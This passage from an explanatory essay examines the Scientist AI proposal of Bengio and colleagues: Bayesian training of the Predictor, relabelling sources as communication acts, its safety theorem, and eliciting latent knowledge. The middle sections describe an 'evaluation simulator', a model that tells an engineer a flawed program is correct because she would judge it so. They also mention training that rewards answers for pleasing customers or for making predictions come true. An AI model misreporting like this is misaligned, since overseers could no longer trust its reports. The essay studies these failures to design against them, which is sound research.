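where $y$ is the statement in question, $x$ is any context supplied with it, $D_n$ is the dataset of $n$ records, and $P_0$ is the prior, the probabilities before seeing any data. The prior covers theories of how the world works and gives shorter theories a higher probability. The training loss is zero only if the Predictor matches the posterior on every question.

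Suppose the *Millbrook Gazette* prints this passage on 4 March 2026: "The town well is clean, the mayor said on Tuesday. A county laboratory found no E. coli in Monday's sample. Millbrook deserves better pipes." The rewritten version might look like this.

| Newspaper sentence | Record in the dataset | Possible causes to consider |
|---|---|---|
| The town well is clean, the mayor said on Tuesday. | The *Gazette* wrote on 4 March that the mayor had said on 3 March that the well was clean. | The mayor said this; the well was clean |
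| A county laboratory found no E. coli in Monday's sample. | The *Gazette* wrote on 4 March that a county laboratory had found no E. coli in a sample from 2 March. | The laboratory found none; the water contained none |
| Millbrook deserves better pipes. | The *Gazette* wrote on 4 March that Millbrook deserved better pipes. | The writer wants better pipes |

The laboratory's result is treated as a communication act here because it comes from a newspaper. If the dataset also included the laboratory's own log, the program could write the logged result in factual syntax: "The test of the sample taken on 2 March detected no E. coli." In either case, it wouldn't write "The well is clean" as an observed fact.

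Suppose that, before processing the article, the Predictor gives the well a 70% chance of being clean. Mayors call clean wells clean 95% of the time and foul wells clean 80% of the time, so the probability that this mayor will call the well clean is about 90%. Pretraining rewards a language model only for estimating that probability correctly, but the Predictor also has to estimate whether the well is clean. The mayor's statement raises the probability that the well is clean only from 70% to 73%. The laboratory's passing result then raises it to 96%, if the laboratory passes 98% of clean samples and 10% of foul ones and the newspaper has reported the result correctly.

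Bengio and colleagues also restrict what training can reward. LawZero gives the example of a footballer for Brazil who predicts that his team will lose, and could make the prediction come true by playing badly. To avoid this, the Predictor's training depends only on a fixed dataset and never on what happens after it gives an answer. This would also remove the incentive to please customers that spoiled the simulated shop assistant.

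They call the resulting system honest because its answers depend on its prior and the evidence, not on what the answers will achieve. Such a system can still be wrong, because its posterior faithfully summarizes the data even when the data are poor.

### What the proofs leave open

Bengio and colleagues prove that a well-trained Predictor will rarely be much more confident than the evidence justifies. If it gives a claim a probability above 0.95 when the exact posterior is below 0.9, the two numbers differ by more than 0.05. Such cases must be rare if training brings the Predictor within 0.05 of the posterior on nearly all the questions people ask it. The proof assumes that training will do this, and it compares the Predictor with the posterior rather than with what is actually true.

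Their main theorem is about safety. It concerns the risk that training will produce a Predictor whose errors combine to cause some serious harm, even though the system also checks the likely effects of an answer before releasing it. They show that

$$\text{probability of a dangerous Predictor}\le C\times R$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar losses, and $C$ limits how much training can increase that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. The theorem doesn't give values for $R$ or $C$. Bengio and colleagues argue less formally that both should be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards them.

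The case for accuracy depends on assuming, without proof, that with enough data the best explanations of what people say will usually include facts about the world. People's beliefs generally have causes in the world, and one fact can explain what many people say in different languages and settings. A theory that includes the fact can therefore be shorter than one that accounts for each statement separately.

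A small calculation shows how much this can save. Suppose ten people have each reported on the same 100 wells, half of which are clean, and each person makes independent mistakes about 10% of the wells. Recording the 1,000 reports separately takes 1,000 bits, where a bit is the information in one coin toss. A theory with a hidden variable for each well needs 100 bits for the wells, plus about 0.47 bits per report to record the mistakes, for a total of about 569 bits.

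But the hidden variable could be each well's reputation instead of the state of its water. If the ten people were repeating local gossip, reputation would shorten the theory just as much. Adding a separate variable for the water would shorten it further only if other records, such as laboratory tests and cases of illness, agreed with one another better than they agreed with the gossip. This is plausible for wells, because dirty water makes people ill, but less plausible for a dead politician's intentions, which may have left few traces other than what people said about them.

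*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) gives some encouragement on a tiny scale. Researchers trained 45 networks, each with 4,051 parameters, to predict sequences in which one variable influenced two others. In one of three settings, the researchers never trained the networks to infer the cause after seeing both effects, but the networks still did it well. However, they had been trained to do so in the other two settings, where the training data revealed the cause. A system trained mostly on communication acts would seldom get this kind of training.

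The other assumption is that factual syntax will keep its meaning on subjects where the data contain few established facts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* offers a loose parallel. Researchers trained a model on documents about many invented facts, each stated in a special tag at the start of its documents. The model then partly treated newly tagged claims as things it had learned in pretraining, and did so more often as the number of training facts increased. A label's effect can therefore extend to new claims, though the claims here were false.

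Bengio and colleagues also list what the program that rewrites the sources must achieve, but give no algorithm for it. The program would have to recognise irony, fiction and quotations within quotations, and decide what counts as a direct measurement. Mistakes in that decision could be especially harmful, because the posterior treats every factual record as certain. Bayes' rule can never lower a probability of 1, whatever the contrary evidence.

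If the program had recorded Painter's 1923 report as the fact "Human cells have 48 chromosomes", no later photograph could have overturned it. It should have recorded that Painter reported counting 48 in certain cells. Bengio and colleagues want to treat scientific theories as communication acts, which would help, but their example of a verified fact is "The Earth orbits the Sun". LawZero's examples include "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both are true, but they are conclusions from many observations, so somebody would have to decide when a conclusion is settled enough to record as a fact. Bengio and colleagues expect rare errors in this process and recommend data checks and extra caution.

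No experiment published since July 2026 seems to have tested the whole proposal. In late November, LawZero's research page listed no experiment on rewriting data in this way, but the page was incomplete and omitted even the July paper. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

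Bengio and colleagues intend to train the Predictor from scratch, but they suggest that researchers could first fine-tune an existing language model on rewritten data, which would take fewer resources. Researchers could then ask the model about the same claim in both forms, such as whether a well is clean and whether the mayor would call it clean. The answers should differ when the mayor has a reason to lie, and the factual answer should stay the same when someone rephrases or translates the question.

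### Morals, missing facts and wordless beliefs

Some philosophers think "Torture is wrong" is true or false in the same way as "The well is clean", while others think it expresses an attitude. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system that sorts claims from other speech needn't take sides, because everyone can agree on whether a certain person said that torture is wrong. They add that the system isn't guaranteed to discover moral truths, if there are any.

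This reply works for the records but not for the next step, where the Explainer has to consider "X is true" whenever someone claims X. Something must decide whether "Torture is wrong" makes a claim or expresses a preference, like "Red is the best colour". A newspaper's statement that a prison sentence was unfair raises the same difficulty. In practice, people could often avoid it by asking a narrower question. LawZero says the Predictor could estimate whether an action would violate a particular moral principle without deciding whether the principle is correct.

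A second difficulty is that factual records are scarce outside mathematics and the sciences. Almost everything written about medieval politics, for example, would count as a communication act. Bengio and colleagues answer that the Predictor would still practise using factual syntax, because it would have to consider whether each chronicler's claim was true. Measurements and proofs on other subjects would provide more direct training.

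But practice is less useful without a way to check the answers. Suppose several chroniclers say the king ordered a murder. The probability that he did would affect the loss only by helping to explain what they wrote. A hidden variable for whether the king was widely blamed might explain their words just as well. Letters from people who had no reason to repeat the accusation might help distinguish between these explanations, but if no such evidence survives, the Predictor should be uncertain.

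The exact posterior over so many claims would also be impossible to calculate. Bengio and colleagues treat it as a target that the Predictor approaches with more computing power. Where the error could be large, they want the system to allow wide margins or give no answer. This is sensible, but the system may then answer fewer of the questions for which people have no other reliable source.

The last objection is that a network may hold information it can't put into words. Scientist AI addresses part of this by making the Explainer state possible causes in ordinary sentences. The Predictor then has to give those causes probabilities that are consistent with each other and support its conclusion. An explanation that merely sounded good would tend to conflict with the other probabilities and increase the loss. Bengio and colleagues concede that some beliefs could remain hidden in the network.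 They say their safety theorem doesn't require a full solution, but knowing everything the system has learned would.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem of getting a system to report what it knows, including things its trainers can't check. They called it eliciting latent knowledge, with "latent" meaning hidden from the people asking. For example, a drone and its operator might receive the same laser readings. The drone's software can use them to work out how far away a wall is, but the operator sees only a meaningless cloud of dots.

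*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer who trains a model to report whether computer programs are correct. If she used only programs she can judge perfectly, all her feedback would be right. But a model that reports what she would conclude would get full marks, just like a model that reports whether the program is correct.

The engineer then gives both models a program with a flaw too subtle for her to notice. Both may have found the flaw, but the second model still says the program is correct, because that is what she would conclude. Friedl and colleagues call the second model an evaluation simulator. It may be just as capable as the honest model, and its answers would look better to the engineer.

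The impossibility theorem generalises this example. Suppose an evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in another situation. If the training method doesn't favour one fully capable model over another, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of the honest model. The proof relies on both models giving the same answers during training. They therefore receive the same reward, and more examples of the same kind can't separate them.

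If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, a model gets more reward by repeating those mistakes than by correcting them, so every fully capable model will be an evaluation simulator. For example, an engineer who always overlooks one kind of bug will reward a model for overlooking it too. Random mistakes are less harmful because the model can't predict them, so it may still get the most reward by reporting its own best guess.

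These results don't show that evaluation simulators are likely. Real training methods favour some models over others, but nobody knows whether they favour honest ones. An honest model might be simpler because it doesn't need to predict the engineer's judgement. But pretraining on human text gives a model a lot of practice at predicting what people would say.

The theorem also depends on several simplifying assumptions:

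- The model gives the best possible answers for its goal, even when conditions change.
- The model and the evaluator divide the world into the same variables, and each question clearly refers to one of them.
- The model makes no mistakes about what it directly observes.
- An honest answer is the single value that the model considers most likely, not a probability.

Dropping the second assumption would probably make the problem harder. A very capable system might describe the world in terms that people don't have, and then it isn't clear what an honest answer to some of their questions would be.

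One possible way around the theorem is to use a proof checker that never makes a mistake, because copying its verdict then always gives the same answer as reporting whether the proof is valid. But few questions have such a checker. Another way is to reward what happens inside the model, not just its answers. Researchers would then need a probe that detects what the model believes rather than what it expects people to say, but probes trained on uncontroversial facts can't reliably distinguish the two.

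Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI. However, Scientist AI is trained differently, since no person marks the Predictor's answers and its loss has only one best solution. These differences would help if the sentence "The program is correct" had a fixed meaning for the system. If the sentence could also mean that engineers would judge the program correct, the same ambiguity would return in a different form.

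A Bayesian system could at least assign some probability to both meanings. Suppose it weights them equally, and the program with the subtle flaw has a 5% chance of being correct (the first meaning) and a 95% chance of being judged correct (the second). The system would answer 0.5, which is less useful than 0.05 but much better than a falsely confident 0.95. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to represent ambiguity in this way. They assume, among other things, that training would preserve the right meaning as one of the possibilities.

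### Learning by looking and acting

Labels showing who wrote a text can't add an observation that nobody wrote down. On a rival view, a machine needs to observe the world for itself and see what happens when it acts. Shanahan's example of checking whether a nearby pot contains water suggests something similar.

*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) mathematically supports the first part of this view. One of its test cases is Mandarin, where speakers can leave out a pronoun if listeners can tell who is meant. Someone watching a television scene can see who has just eaten, but the transcript may read only "Ate already." The researchers tested whether language models' activations contained enough information to recover the missing pronouns, and compared these models with ones trained on both images and text.

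Rewriting the transcript as a communication act would record that a character said "Ate already" in a certain episode, but it wouldn't restore the missing pronoun, so it would still be unclear who had eaten. Other lines often make this clear. When they don't, the system needs the picture. Pictures have limits too. A video of the mayor drinking from the well doesn't show whether the water contains bacteria.

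There is also a mathematical argument that capable agents must learn how the world works. Friedl and colleagues cite a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that keep making good decisions when their surroundings change. The closer an agent comes to making the best possible decisions after any such change, the closer its internal model must be to the true pattern of cause and effect. The result covers almost all environments in which the best decision depends on the surroundings and the agent's choice affects only its reward.

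Friedl and colleagues give the example of a weather reporter, a system that reads measurements from a weather station and answers questions about the wind. If the wind gauge jams and always shows zero, a system that has learned only to repeat the gauge will be wrong on every windy day. To keep giving good answers after learning about the fault, a system must represent the wind as distinct from the gauge's reading and estimate the wind from other evidence. The processes that produce written reports can also become unreliable, for example when a newspaper gets a new owner.

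The theorem concerns what a capable agent has learned, not how, so it doesn't show that a system has to act in order to learn about causes. A text-trained system might learn the same causes from records of other people's experiments. But a good model of the world doesn't guarantee honest reports, since the evaluation simulator may model the faulty program accurately and still misreport it.

One clear advantage of acting is that the system can choose its evidence. In the example of the three travellers, testing a well that they had all called clean was far more informative than testing one where Ada disagreed with the other two. A system that can request a test could ask for the more useful one, while a system given a fixed dataset has only the tests people happened to run.

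Bengio and colleagues keep action out of the Predictor because a system rewarded for the results of its actions could learn to pursue those results instead of describing the world accurately. Their design puts any action in a separate program that people can inspect. New observations can be added to the dataset for a later round of training, as long as the Predictor is not rewarded for causing them. Scientist AI can therefore learn from experiments, including ones that the separate program carries out.

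The two approaches therefore complement each other. Relabelling helps a system avoid treating a claim as a fact, and observation gives it facts with which to judge the claim. In the 1840s, astronomers used recorded measurements of irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to infer the existence and position of Neptune. But it took a telescope observation by Johann Galle, in September 1846, to confirm that the planet was there and correct its calculated position by one degree.
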